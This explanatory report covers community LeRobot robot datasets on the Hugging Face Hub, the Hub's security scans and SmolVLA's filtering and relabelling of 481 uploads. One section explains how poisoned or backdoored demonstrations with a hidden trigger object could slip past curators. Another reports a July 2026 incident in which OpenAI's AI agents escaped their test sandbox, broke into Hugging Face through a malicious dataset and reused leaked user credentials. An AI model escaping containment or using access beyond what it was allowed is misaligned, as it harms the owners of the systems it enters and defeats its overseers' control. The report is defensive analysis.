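# Community-uploaded LeRobot datasets as training data for open robot policies

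## How a hobbyist's robot recording becomes training data

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source library for recording robot data and for training and running the models that control robots. Hobbyists, students and university labs use it to record themselves steering cheap robot arms through small tasks, such as putting a brick in a bowl. They post the recordings on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website where anyone with an account can share machine-learning models and datasets. Other teams download hundreds of these recordings, pool them and train general-purpose robot models on the result. Hugging Face's SmolVLA (2025) and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2 (2026) were both trained on such pools. The teams mostly do not know the people who made the recordings, so they have to judge an upload from its files. Someone could in principle use an upload to teach a robot something it should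 not do.

### Learning from demonstrations

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers traditionally wrote policies by hand, from equations describing the arm and the objects it would touch. In imitation learning, "the user simply shows the robot what to do" (*A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, 2019). The simplest form is behavioural cloning, the method behind the household robot system in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023). A neural network is trained to predict the human's movement at each moment of a demonstration from the camera images and joint positions. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the library, writes what the network learns as p(a | s), the probability of an action a given a state s. The network learns a distribution because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators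 pass to the left of a cup and half to the right, a network that learned only the average would drive the arm into the cup. Behavioural cloning needs no reward signal, which makes it practical for amateurs, but it also means that training doesn't measure whether the task was completed, so the network copies good and bad demonstrations alike.

The small policies that many LeRobot users train, such as ACT, do a single task in a single setting. Cadene and colleagues report that users get good ACT policies from as few as 50 demonstrations, but must retrain whenever the conditions change. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is more general. It takes camera images, a text instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and outputs movements, so the same model can pick up a brick or wipe a table depending on the instruction. Developers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), which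 reads images and text and so already links the word "bowl" to the look of a bowl, and train it further on robot demonstrations. SmolVLA is a small VLA with 450 million parameters, while π0, from Physical Intelligence, has 3.5 billion. To learn to follow instructions, a VLA needs training data that covers many tasks, rooms and objects, with descriptions in words, and one lab with one table cannot supply that range.

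### From the arm to the Hub

Most community recordings use the SO-100 arm or its successor, the SO-101. Both are low-cost and 3D-printable, with six joints. NVIDIA's *LeRobot*, a unit in a robotics course, lists these as base, shoulder, elbow, wrist pitch, wrist roll and gripper. The arms usually come in pairs. In teleoperation, the user moves the leader arm by hand, and the follower arm copies the movement to do the task. Cadene and colleagues put the cost at about €225, against roughly €21,000 for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot.

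After assembling and calibrating the arms, the user sets up one or more cameras. The example in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* has one camera above the table and one on the wrist, both filming at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second. The user then runs a single record command, giving the robot type, the cameras, the name of the dataset repository, the number of episodes (recorded attempts at the task) and a short sentence describing the task, which in the example is "put the red brick in a bowl".

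In Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, a recording session defaults to 50 episodes of up to 60 seconds each, with up to 60 seconds after each one to reset the scene. A session can take up to 100 minutes, but the right arrow key ends an episode early, and most attempts at a simple task take far less than a minute. The left arrow key discards the current attempt so that it can be recorded again. Failed grasps therefore remain in a finished dataset mainly when its maker did not bother to delete them or thought them worth keeping. The tutorial recommends recording at least 50 episodes, ten for each position of the object, with fixed cameras and a consistent way of grasping. It also suggests checking the camera set-up by asking whether a person could do the task by looking only at the images.

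When the last episode ends or the user presses escape, LeRobot encodes the video and uploads everything to the user's account on the Hub. It also adds the tag "LeRobot", which other people use to find the dataset. In a copy of the recording code hosted by D-Robotics, a robotics company, uploading is on and the private setting is off by default, so a beginner who changes neither setting publishes the dataset.

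LeRobot writes the dataset's public page from a template, and the page often has little information. On the Hugging Face page for one SO-101 dataset of 120 episodes, the homepage and paper fields still contain the placeholder "More Information Needed". The page can also be inaccurate. The page for another Hugging Face dataset, recorded while testing a policy, lists zero total episodes, although the dataset contains rows. Anyone can still train a policy on the files, or run LeRobot's replay command, which plays the recorded actions from any dataset on the user's own arm.

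### Inside a LeRobot dataset

The LeRobot format, documented on Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* page, consists of tables, video and metadata. The tables are in Parquet, a compact file type for large tables, and have one row for each video frame. For an SO-101, each row holds six numbers for the state (where the follower arm's joints are), six for the action (where the leader arm is directing them to go), a timestamp, and index numbers for the frame, episode and task. The video is in MP4, with a separate stream for each camera.

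A LeRobot dataset includes several metadata files. One, info.json, holds the frame rate, the robot type, the names and sizes of all the columns, and the total numbers of episodes, frames and tasks. For one SO-101 dataset on Hugging Face, it lists 81 episodes, 98,002 frames, 30 frames a second and one task, or about 54 minutes of movement at 40 seconds an episode. Another file, stats.json, holds the mean, spread and range of every column, which training code uses to put the joint values on a common scale. A third file assigns a number to each task description, and the rows of the data table store only that number.

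The task description therefore matters a great deal. In the 81-episode dataset, one sentence labels all 98,002 frames, and a VLA that trains on them learns to connect that sentence with those movements. Some uploaders give the description little thought. The task file in siqiLi's SO-100 dataset *so100_test3* is 32 bytes long, and field names and punctuation take up nearly all of that, so the description can be only a few characters. Vague and missing descriptions are common enough that the teams behind the large pools rewrite them automatically.

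Version 3.0, which Hugging Face announced in September 2025, changed how the data is divided into files more than it changed the data itself. Version 2 stored each episode in separate files. One version 2.1 dataset on Hugging Face, with 50 episodes recorded by two cameras, consists of 50 tables and 100 videos. This is harmless for a hobbyist, but the announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset:v3.0* (2025), explains that file systems struggle when a collection reaches millions of episodes. Version 3.0 packs many episodes into each table and video file, so a reader has to rely on the metadata to find where each episode starts and ends. The task file has changed as well. The reference page describes it as a text file, while Hugging Face's newer *Releasing physical AI data & models* describes it as a Parquet table. Training code can also stream frames directly from the Hub, so a team can train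 on an upload without saving it to its own disks.

The table below separates what the uploader types or chooses from what the software fills in.

| Item | Where it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | The dataset's address on the Hub | The uploader types it |
| Task description | Task file | The uploader types it, usually once per session |
| Robot type | info.json | The uploader chooses it in the record command |
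| Camera names | info.json and the video folders | The uploader types them |
| Frame rate | info.json | 30 by default; the uploader can change it |
| Joint positions, actions, timestamps | Parquet tables | The software, from the arms |
| Video | MP4 files | The software, from the cameras |
| Episode lengths, totals, statistics | Metadata files | The software calculates them |
| Tags, licence, public description | The dataset's page | A template; the uploader can add to it or edit it |

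Users usually record a dataset with LeRobot and then upload it, but they can also push a folder of existing files to the Hub by hand. The files are ordinary tables, videos and text that common tools can open and change. The fields a user types in are the most likely to be wrong by accident. The fields LeRobot writes are reliable only if nobody has edited them since.

### Why teams pool the uploads, and how many there are

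Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Nothing comparable exists for robot movement, because each hour of data needs a physical robot and a person to operate it. *LeRobot Community Datasets*, a Hugging Face post from May 2025, therefore argues for using volunteers. It says that most robot data comes from academic labs, where a few people record under controlled conditions, and that one dataset tends to dominate even a collection of millions of demonstrations. A robot trained only on such data copes badly with a new kitchen or an unfamiliar spoon. The post attributes this more to the data than to model design, and proposes an "ImageNet of robotics" that people would record at home, at school and wherever else they have a robot arm.

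LeRobot's community datasets resemble ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that helped set off the boom in image recognition in the early 2010s, in their variety, but the comparison works less well for labelling. ImageNet's researchers gathered the pictures themselves and paid workers to check what each one showed. A LeRobot contributor supplies the images, movements and label together, and any checking happens afterwards, if at all. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in hosting more datasets, although many people outside the company also complain about the shortage of robot data.

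Volunteers did respond, and Hugging Face (2026) counted 1,145 robotics datasets on the Hub for 2024 and 26,991 for 2025, when robotics was the largest dataset category. Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) puts the number at 60,000 by mid-2026, citing *LeRobot Project Pulse* (2026), a dashboard with a warning that its numbers may be estimates. The Hub reached a million datasets in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026), so robotics would make up about 6% of them. These totals cover every kind of robot and include large academic and corporate collections converted to the LeRobot format.

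Two counts of datasets recorded with SO arms differ, with the later one finding nearly twice as many episodes in far fewer datasets. In September 2025, Cadene and colleagues found more than 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format from over 2,200 contributors. Of these, 5,161 came from SO-100 arms and 3,965 from SO-101 arms, with about 137,000 episodes between them. A developer who searched the Hub eleven months later reported 5,684 SO-family datasets in a blog post, *Survey* (2026), with 264,338 episodes and about 1,248 hours of recording, real and simulated together.

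Deletions could explain part of the gap, but the counting method probably matters more. The developer searched for repositories tagged so100 or so101, but not every SO dataset has either tag. The 120-episode dataset with the unfilled page comes from an SO-101 according to its metadata, but its only tag is "LeRobot", so a search for those tags would miss it. The August figure is therefore better read as a minimum number of datasets. It also comes from one developer's post, which draws on reports by AI agents, and no one seems to have repeated the count.

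SO datasets average about 15 episodes each in the 2025 count and about 47 in the 2026 count. A few very large uploads, including one with 11,000 simulated episodes, raise the later average. Episodes in the August sweep average 17 seconds.

The SO pool has many datasets but, by the standards of robotics, not especially many episodes. In September 2025 the Hub had only 588 datasets from the Franka Panda, an expensive arm common in research labs, but they held about 927,000 episodes, nearly seven times as many as all the SO datasets together. The SO pool is still more than three times as long as DROID, a well-known academic collection of about 350 hours recorded on Franka arms, even if part of the pool is simulated. A team that wants its model to run on an SO-101 also has reason to prefer community data because the recordings come from the same arm, with the same six joints. About 855 of the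 1,248 hours already match the most common setup exactly, a single six-joint arm recorded at 30 frames a second. Data from other arms needs converting first.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means adding data to a training set to make the trained model misbehave. Suppose a prankster uploads recordings labelled "put the red brick in a bowl" in which the arm always sets the brick down beside the bowl. If a pooled dataset included enough of them, a model trained on it might miss the bowl. Anyone who tested the model on this task would see the problem but might not guess the cause.

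A backdoor is poisoning whose effect appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. Suppose the prankster's arm puts the brick in the bowl properly in most recordings, but whenever a yellow rubber duck is on the table, it waves at the camera and leaves the brick alone. A model with this backdoor would do well in every test without a duck and wave only when the duck was in view. The trigger here is an object, but it could also be a phrase in the instruction. Behavioural cloning alone does not prevent this, because the training procedure links a duck with a wave just as it links the word "bowl" with a movement towards a bowl. Experiments are needed to determine how much poisoned data such a backdoor requires.

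Practitioners also use "poison" for accidental damage. The developer who counted the SO datasets, for example, warned in the same post that uncurated simulated episodes "are how you poison a corpus silently". In this report, poisoning is always deliberate, and data that is bad by accident is called poor data.

Poor data and hostile data need different checks. Someone who uploads a poor dataset has no reason to hide its faults, so blank descriptions, episodes a few frames long and wrist cameras labelled as front cameras are usually easy to spot. Hugging Face's May 2025 post lists faults of this kind and ends with a recording checklist that covers lighting, focus, frame rate, camera names and the length of the task description. The checklist is sensible for its purpose, and most filters that pooling teams have published since then check for the same kinds of fault. But someone who uploads a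 hostile dataset wants it to pass, and no item on the checklist covers who the uploader is or why they made the recording. An attacker who records carefully could meet every point, while a well-meaning beginner with a shaky webcam and a task called "test" would fail several.

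## What the Hugging Face Hub checks when a dataset is uploaded

Hugging Face scans every file uploaded to the Hub, including those in LeRobot datasets, for malicious software and leaked passwords. This helps protect people from files with hidden code that would take over their computers when opened. But someone can poison a robot policy with normal files, such as a video of an arm putting a brick down beside the bowl and a matching table of joint positions. These files do harm only when someone trains a model on them.

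### The automatic scans

The broadest scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it runs on every file at each commit, or saved set of changes to a repository. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that ClamAV checks for the signatures of known malware, which are patterns already found in malicious programs. Cisco, the networking company, has announced that it will scan every public file on the Hub with an updated version of ClamAV. The scan includes a robot dataset's videos and tables, so it could catch a known virus inside one of them, but it doesn't check whether the robot did its task correctly.

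The files are already on the Hub when the scan runs. Hugging Face says that scanning can take a few minutes and that a file with no badge may still be waiting. If ClamAV flags a file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove the file. An owner who uploaded an infected file on purpose will presumably ignore this advice, and other users then rely on the warning for protection.

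Hugging Face has a separate scan for pickle files. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, uses it by default for model weights. Loading a pickle file can run code, so a malicious model can attack the computer that opens it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the scanner extracts the names of the software components a file would import, without running the file. The Hub then lists them beside the file and highlights any that seem suspicious.

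Hugging Face warns that the pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof". CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models on the Hub that the scanner had missed, probably because their makers had compressed them in a different format from the usual one. The security firm ReversingLabs found and reported the models, and Hugging Face quickly removed them.

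A LeRobot dataset in the standard format has no pickle files, so the pickle scan has nothing to check. This makes the dataset safer to download, because Parquet and MP4 files hold data rather than Python instructions. However, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists a pickle-based vulnerability in LeRobot's own software, CVE-2026-25874, disclosed on 29 April. Such a flaw puts computers at risk but does not affect whether a recording is genuine.

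On each upload, Hugging Face also runs TruffleHog, a program that finds passwords and access keys. If it finds a key and confirms that the key still works, the uploader gets an email, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. Uploaders can turn these emails off. The scan mainly protects the uploader, but it can indirectly help prevent poisoning, because a stranger who finds the right key can change the uploader's datasets.

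Two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan the Hub, and both focus on models. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, the company's Guardian product catches exploits in pickle files and in Keras, another model format. Hugging Face's page on JFrog describes a scanner that reads model files and examines any code in them, since code inside a model is not always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists the formats that its Xray product covers, which include H5, pickle, NumPy and GGUF but not Parquet or MP4.

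| Scan | What it reads | What it could find in a standard LeRobot dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file, for known malware | A known virus inside a video or table file |
| Pickle scan | The imports in pickle files | Nothing, unless the uploader has added a pickle file |
| TruffleHog | Files, for passwords and access keys | A key that the uploader left in by accident |
| Protect AI and JFrog | Mostly model files | Probably nothing |

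None of these scans compares the movements in a video with the task description, or one episode with another, so a dataset can get a clean badge even if its demonstrations are careless or hostile. For the same reason, the number of security warnings on the Hub doesn't indicate how many poisoned robot datasets it holds.

### What a person could check

Hugging Face's documentation of its scanners does not mention anyone approving a dataset before it goes public, which would be an enormous job with about a million datasets on the Hub. The SO-101 dataset with placeholders on its page and the SO-100 dataset with a task description of a few characters were both uploaded, so neither LeRobot's upload step nor the Hub requires a usable label. They are therefore very unlikely to check whether the arm did what the label describes.

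The Hub's servers open datasets automatically and can return the first rows for anyone to view. In a LeRobot dataset those rows are mostly numbers, and it is very hard to tell from them whether, for example, a brick ended up in a bowl. The videos are far more useful. LeRobot's online visualizer plays an episode's videos beside graphs of the joint values, and a viewer would soon notice an arm that kept missing the bowl.

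Watching all the SO-arm recordings in the August 2026 count would take roughly seven months of full-time work. A backdoor is also harder to spot than an arm missing a bowl. If a rubber duck appeared on the table in a few episodes, a viewer would have to notice that the arm behaved differently in exactly those episodes, and might reasonably assume that someone was fooling around.

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The same clause covers malware, spam and excessive or irrelevant data. A dataset made to sabotage robot arms would probably break this rule, since an arm is a device. However, the clause's examples of malicious code are trojans and viruses, which suggests that Hugging Face had software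 in mind.

Enforcing the rule would depend on someone recognising the sabotage. Hugging Face asks people to email it if they think a file is unsafe, and the ReversingLabs case suggests that it acts on good reports. ReversingLabs could point to harmful code, but someone reporting a poisoned robot dataset would have much weaker evidence, because clumsy recordings are common on the Hub and little in the files would show that the uploader meant harm.

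Taking down a dataset also does not remove its copies. Truffle Security searched the Hub's public datasets for working passwords and keys, and *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) reports that one access key turned up in 1,131 datasets. Somebody had pasted the key into a ChatGPT conversation, which became part of a public collection of chat logs that other people copied. Similarly, if Hugging Face removed a hostile robot dataset after a curator had copied it into a pooled collection, the episodes would stay in the collection until the curator removed them too, and removing them would not change any model already trained on them.

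### The July 2026 intrusion

There is at least one well-documented case of malicious datasets on the Hub, but they targeted Hugging Face's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find solutions to the test there.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. The Hub's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited weaknesses in the processing software to run code on a server. From there the agents reached credentials and internal systems. The scans that the Hub runs at each commit did not prevent this. Hugging Face says it has since closed the weaknesses.

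Whether the agents changed other people's datasets matters more to anyone training on Hub data. Hugging Face said in its July disclosure that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that run on the Hub). It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents gained access to five datasets that held solutions to cybersecurity benchmarks. They read an internal database belonging to the dataset servers but did not write to it, and Hugging Face listed customer-facing datasets as unaffected.

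Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the database finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined, and that the absence of bulk copying in the logs it reviewed does not prove that no data left its systems. Hugging Face later softened its description of the five datasets, saying only that their names and files suggested a connection to the benchmarks. Such qualifications are normal for an investigation of this size, and Dubach treats the dated corrections as a good sign.

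OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, describes agents writing to public datasets on the Hub. The agents published new datasets, passed commands and results through one and stored encrypted private data in another. Public repositories therefore changed during the intrusion, at least in that agents added files to them. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement if "tampering" means altering what contributors had already published. OpenAI says the agents "repurposed" one public dataset repository, which leaves open whether it already held somebody's data.

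The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test, and tampering with robot recordings would not have helped them. How they got access to people's accounts matters more for robot data. OpenAI says that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and passed the credentials to other agents. No one had to trick the account holders, because their credentials were already public.

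### Accounts, stolen keys and changing files

An attacker can upload a poisoned dataset without stealing an account, since anyone can create an account. The advantage of a stolen one is its history. A curator may be less wary of a contributor with two years of good recordings than of an account created last week, and anyone who has that contributor's key can add to those recordings or replace them.

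Ayrey found 787 Hugging Face access tokens that still worked in public datasets. Of these, 237 allowed the holder to write to repositories, and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation. Among the tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 were in collections that somebody else had scraped from the web, and 63 were in the owner's own uploads. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it benefits from concern about them, but it did check that each token worked. The total is small compared with the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories it set out to scan, so the risk to any one hobbyist is low.

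Hobbyists have less protection than companies. Hugging Face automatically cancels any of its access tokens that appear in a public repository belonging to an organisation on its Enterprise plan. Other users get an email, and Ayrey says many of them do nothing about it. The Hub also offers two-factor login, but this mainly protects against stolen passwords, since programs that use an access token do not have to log in with a password each time.

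Commit signing is a stronger check on who made a change. A user can create a GPG key, a cryptographic key that stays on their own computer, and sign each commit with it. Someone who had stolen only the user's access token could still upload files but could not sign them as the user. Hugging Face says that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. If the uploader is a stranger, a signature shows only that the commit came from whoever holds the key, not who that person is or why they recorded the data. Signing is also optional, so a curator who rejected unsigned datasets would lose many honest ones.

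A dataset can change after a curator has watched all of it. Hugging Face describes repositories on the Hub as version-controlled folders that use Git. The owner can add, replace or delete files at any time, and each change becomes a new commit in the history. Suppose a team inspects a dataset and finds nothing wrong with it, but the owner, or someone with the owner's token, later replaces a video and its table. If the team's training program then downloads the dataset without specifying a version, it may get files that nobody on the team has seen.

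Git gives every commit an identifier calculated from its contents, and a program that requests a particular commit gets the files exactly as they were at that point. A team can record the identifier when it inspects a dataset and use it for every later download. It could also keep its own copy in case the owner deletes the repository. The identifier matters more when a team streams data straight from the Hub, which LeRobot allows, because the team then has no copy of its own to compare with.

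The history is less helpful for finding out what changed. Git can show the exact edits to a text file, but for videos and Parquet tables it shows little more than that the file is different. Version 3.0 of the LeRobot format makes this slightly worse because a changed file no longer corresponds to a particular episode, so a curator would have to compare the old and new versions to find which episode changed.

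## SmolVLA: 481 community datasets, filtered and relabelled

The Hub's scans don't check what the arm does, so a team that pools uploads has to judge them itself. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., June 2025) is the first well-documented case of a team doing this at scale. The paper lists the training datasets, prints the prompt used to rewrite task descriptions, and compares the model with and without community data. It gives much less detail about how the team chose the datasets, and Hugging Face later described part of the process differently.

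### What the recordings could change in the model

About 100 million of SmolVLA's 450 million parameters belong to the action expert, the part that produces movements. Most of the rest belong to SmolVLM-2, a small VLM. To make the model faster, the team kept only the first 16 layers of SmolVLM-2's language model. They also froze the VLM during training, so the uploads could change only how the arm responds to a bowl, not how SmolVLA recognises one or reads the word "bowl". The action expert still has access to the VLM's features for everything in view, so it could learn to react to any object on the table.

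The action expert outputs actions in chunks of 50, or about 1.7 seconds of movement at 30 frames a second. In tests on real arms, the robot carried out the whole chunk before taking a new observation.

The action expert learns by flow matching. The training program takes a recorded chunk of actions, A, and mixes it with random noise, ε. A number τ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, from pure noise at 0 to the recorded actions at 1. The expert sees the mixture and the VLM's features, o, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded actions. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction, v:

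L = E ‖ v(τA + (1 − τ)ε, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

To control a robot, the expert turns pure noise into a chunk of movements by taking ten small steps in the directions it predicts. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the model doesn't have to average them. Shukor and colleagues print the target as ε − A, which points back towards the noise and does not match the mixture as they write it. The sign is only a convention if the steps at run time follow it too. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, flow matching reached 80.25% success, against 75.25% for a version that predicted the actions directly.

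SmolVLA is trained by behavioural cloning, which gives failed attempts as much weight as successful ones, so the policy's quality depends heavily on which recordings the team includes.

### Choosing the datasets

Shukor and colleagues selected 481 datasets from the Hub, with about 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours of recording at 30 frames a second. The average dataset has 48 episodes of 15 seconds each. Pretraining ran for the equivalent of almost five passes through all the data.

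The caption of the table that reports these totals mistakenly gives the size of the set as about 10 million episodes. That is the number of frames, and it overstates the episode count by a factor of more than 400. The caption also describes the set as at least an order of magnitude smaller than other leading ones, which is true only with the correct episode count. OpenVLA, an earlier open VLA, trained on around a million episodes, more than 40 times as many as SmolVLA.

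The team filtered by robot type, number of episodes, "overall data quality" and frame coverage. The paper gives no thresholds and does not define quality or coverage, so another team could not repeat the selection from this description. All the pretraining data came from the SO-100, but that restriction still leaves many datasets to choose from. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) found that 57% of a random sample of 976 datasets with the LeRobot tag declared an SO-100 or SO-101 arm in their metadata. Uploaders choose that entry themselves, however, and at least one name on SmolVLA's list, "lerobot-aloha", suggests a different robot.

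The data card for *Community Dataset v1*, a part of the pool that Hugging Face later published, is more specific. It lists frame rate, a minimum number of episodes and "some qualitative assessment of video qualities". For this the team used FilterLeRobotData, a web app on the Hub. So somebody looked at video and judged its quality, which a metadata filter cannot do. The card does not include how much of each dataset that person watched or what counted as a bad video. One person could watch a single camera view of all 98 hours in about two and a half working weeks, so a full review was possible, but Hugging Face does not claim to have done one.

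It is also unclear whether the team applied these filters to all 481 datasets or only used them to pick the 128 it published. The published datasets average 87 episodes. If they all come from the original 481, the other 353 average only about 33, which suggests a stricter minimum for the published ones. In that case, much of SmolVLA's training data may have been filtered less strictly than the card describes.

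The dataset names in the paper's appendix give some idea of what passed the filtering. People recorded robot arms doing tasks as varied as playing chess and tic-tac-toe, folding tea towels, soldering, pouring coffee and turning food on a barbecue. A single lab would be unlikely to record all of these.

At least ten of the other dataset names end in "anomaly", each with a partner that ends in "expert", and at least six end in "error". A name is weak evidence of what a video shows, but the "anomaly" and "error" datasets look like deliberate recordings of failures, which are useful for training a system to detect faults. In SmolVLA's training set, they would have served as demonstrations to copy. A filter for long, sharp, well-lit videos would not reject a failure that was filmed well.

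More than a dozen dataset names on the list end in "cropped_resized", and most of them also appear without that ending. The pool therefore probably contains some recordings twice, which gives them extra weight in training. Many of the copies come from the account aractingi, which has more than two dozen datasets on the list and apparently belongs to Michel Aractingi, a SmolVLA author. Another author, Dana Aubakirova, seems to have contributed at least eight. So the community datasets include some from the SmolVLA team, which had much better reason to trust its own recordings than a stranger's.

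### Faults in the uploads

The May 2025 Hugging Face post, published a month before SmolVLA, describes the faults the company's staff found while cleaning community datasets. Poor task descriptions were among the worst. Some were empty, some were single words such as "Hold" or "Up", and others were leftover placeholders such as "task desc". A VLA trained on such a dataset learns to associate "task desc" with whatever the arm was doing. Descriptions of the steps within a task were also often missing.

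Camera names were also inconsistent. Many datasets had a camera called "images.laptop", which filmed the table from outside in some datasets and was mounted on the gripper in others. Uploaders had named the device but left out its position, which a model needs.

Some episodes were also broken, with only one or a few frames. Some uploaders had tried to remove bad episodes by deleting the Parquet files by hand without renumbering the rest, which left gaps in the sequence that the metadata did not reflect. Datasets from the same type of robot sometimes used different numbers of values for state and actions. A second arm would explain some of these cases, because it doubles the six values, but Hugging Face does not give the causes.

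The recording checklist at the end of the post recommends two camera views, a steady picture in neutral light, a resolution of at least 480 by 640 and about 30 frames a second. The background should be plain and still, or vary in a controlled way, and only the follower arm and the objects should move. The leader arm should stay out of the picture, because a policy that can see it may learn to copy it and then have nothing to follow when it runs alone.

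The checklist also covers the fields uploaders fill in. Camera names should give the camera's position, as in "images.top", and names for wrist cameras should include their orientation. The robot type should be correct, and anyone who deletes episodes should update the metadata. A task description should be 25 to 50 characters long and state the aim, as in "Pick the yellow lego block and put it in the box". Uploaders should not use names such as "task1" or "demo2".

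### Rewriting the task descriptions

A checklist cannot fix datasets already on the Hub, so Shukor and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small VLM with about three billion parameters, rewrite the descriptions. For each dataset, they gave the model a sample of representative frames and the uploader's original description.

The prompt begins with the existing description, followed by an instruction to write a very short, clear and complete sentence, in at most 30 characters, about what the robot arm does. It includes "Pick up the cube and place it in the box" and "open the drawer" as examples. The sentence must start with an action verb such as "Pick", "Place" or "Open" and give the main action.

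The 30-character limit leaves little room for detail. The cube example in the prompt is itself 40 characters long, and Hugging Face's own model description, the one about the yellow lego block, has 48. To keep to the limit, a model would have to drop the colour, the destination or both, and if there are two blocks on the table, the colour is needed to tell them apart. Even so, "Pick up the block" is far better than "task desc", and short labels make the wording more consistent across similar datasets.

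Including the original description in the prompt makes sense because still images can be ambiguous. A few frames of an arm beside a half-open drawer do not show whether the arm is opening or closing it, and the uploader's description may settle this. But a wrong description, whether mistaken or deliberately misleading, can lead the model to write a wrong replacement.

The procedure also seems to relabel whole datasets rather than individual episodes. If 47 of 50 episodes show the arm putting a cube in a box and three show something else, a handful of representative frames will probably miss the three, and all 50 episodes will get the same description. Shukor and colleagues do not report how many descriptions the model changed or how often the new ones were right. Checking a few dozen by hand would have given readers some idea of their accuracy.

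Hugging Face's data card describes the same step differently. It does not mention a VLM, and according to the card, the team "manually curated the task descriptions" for the published part.

| | Shukor and colleagues | Hugging Face's data card |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 481 | 128 |
| Episodes | About 22,900 | 11,132 |
| Filters | Robot type, episode count, overall quality, frame coverage | Frame rate, minimum episode count, a look at video quality |
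| Task descriptions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote them from frames and the old description | People curated them by hand |

Both accounts could be true if the VLM wrote descriptions for all 481 datasets and people then corrected those for the 128. But Hugging Face does not say when the manual work was done. If the team did it after training, for the release, the published descriptions are better than the ones SmolVLA learned from, and training on them would not repeat the original experiment. The difference could be large, since the published part holds almost half of the pool's episodes.

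### Sorting the cameras by hand

The team assigned each camera by hand to one of a few standard views, giving priority to top, wrist and side, and renamed these OBS_IMAGE_1, OBS_IMAGE_2 and OBS_IMAGE_3. If a dataset had more views than the model used, the training program dropped the extra ones.

Camera order matters because the model receives its images in a fixed sequence. If the wrist camera comes first in one dataset and second in another, the model has to work out which view it has from the image alone. Shukor and colleagues found that inconsistent names harmed pretraining and that a consistent order helped with this amount of data, but they report no numbers for either effect.

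The published datasets have about two videos per episode, so the whole pool probably had close to a thousand cameras to sort, and someone presumably looked at a frame from each. This may be the only step in which a person saw part of every dataset, since the description of the quality filter is unclear about how much footage anyone watched. A single frame is enough to tell a wrist camera from a top camera, but it doesn't show whether the robot completed its task.

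### Results with and without community data

The main evidence that the uploads helped comes from three tasks on a real SO-100 arm: putting a cube in a box, stacking a red cube on a blue one, and sorting a red and a blue cube into boxes on the right and left. The team recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, ten for each of five starting positions. It then fine-tuned two versions of SmolVLA on them and compared the results, with one version pretrained on the community datasets and the other without that pretraining.

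The scores include partial credit. In pick-and-place and stacking, a successful grasp earns half a point and a successful placement earns the other half. Sorting has four quarter-points, one for each grasp and one for each cube placed in the right box. A 50% "success rate" on pick-and-place could therefore mean that the arm grasped the cube every time but never put it in the box.

| Policy | Pick and place | Stacking | Sorting | Average |
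|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, one model per task | 70% | 50% | 25% | 48.3% |
| SmolVLA without community data, one model per task | 55% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| SmolVLA without community data, one model for all tasks | 80% | 40% | 35% | 51.7% |
| SmolVLA with community data, one model for all tasks | 75% | 90% | 70% | 78.3% |
| π0, one model for all tasks | 100% | 40% | 45% | 61.7% |

Community data raised the average success rate from 51.7% to 78.3%. All of the gain came from stacking and sorting, while the score for pick-and-place fell slightly. Without the community data, SmolVLA did about as well as ACT, which is much smaller and isn't pretrained on robot data. The pretrained version also trained for 200,000 more steps, but the team found that far fewer steps on the target tasks worked nearly as well, so the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

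π0 was perfect on pick-and-place but much worse on the two harder tasks, despite having pretrained on 10,000 hours of robot data, about a hundred times as much as SmolVLA. A likely reason is that SmolVLA's 98 hours came from the same kind of arm as the test, while π0's came from many kinds of robot. That would be a good argument for community data, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the matching arm from that of other differences between the models.

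One weakness is that Shukor and colleagues do not report how many trials these scores are based on, although they report ten per task in simulation and ten for a speed test. Every task score is a multiple of 5%, as ten trials with half-points would produce. If there were ten, each average rests on only 30 attempts. Scores could also change considerably without any change in training. The same pretrained model's sorting score dropped from 70% to 50% when the team used a faster control method, in which the arm keeps moving while the model computes its next actions. The 27-point rise in the average is still large enough to take seriously.

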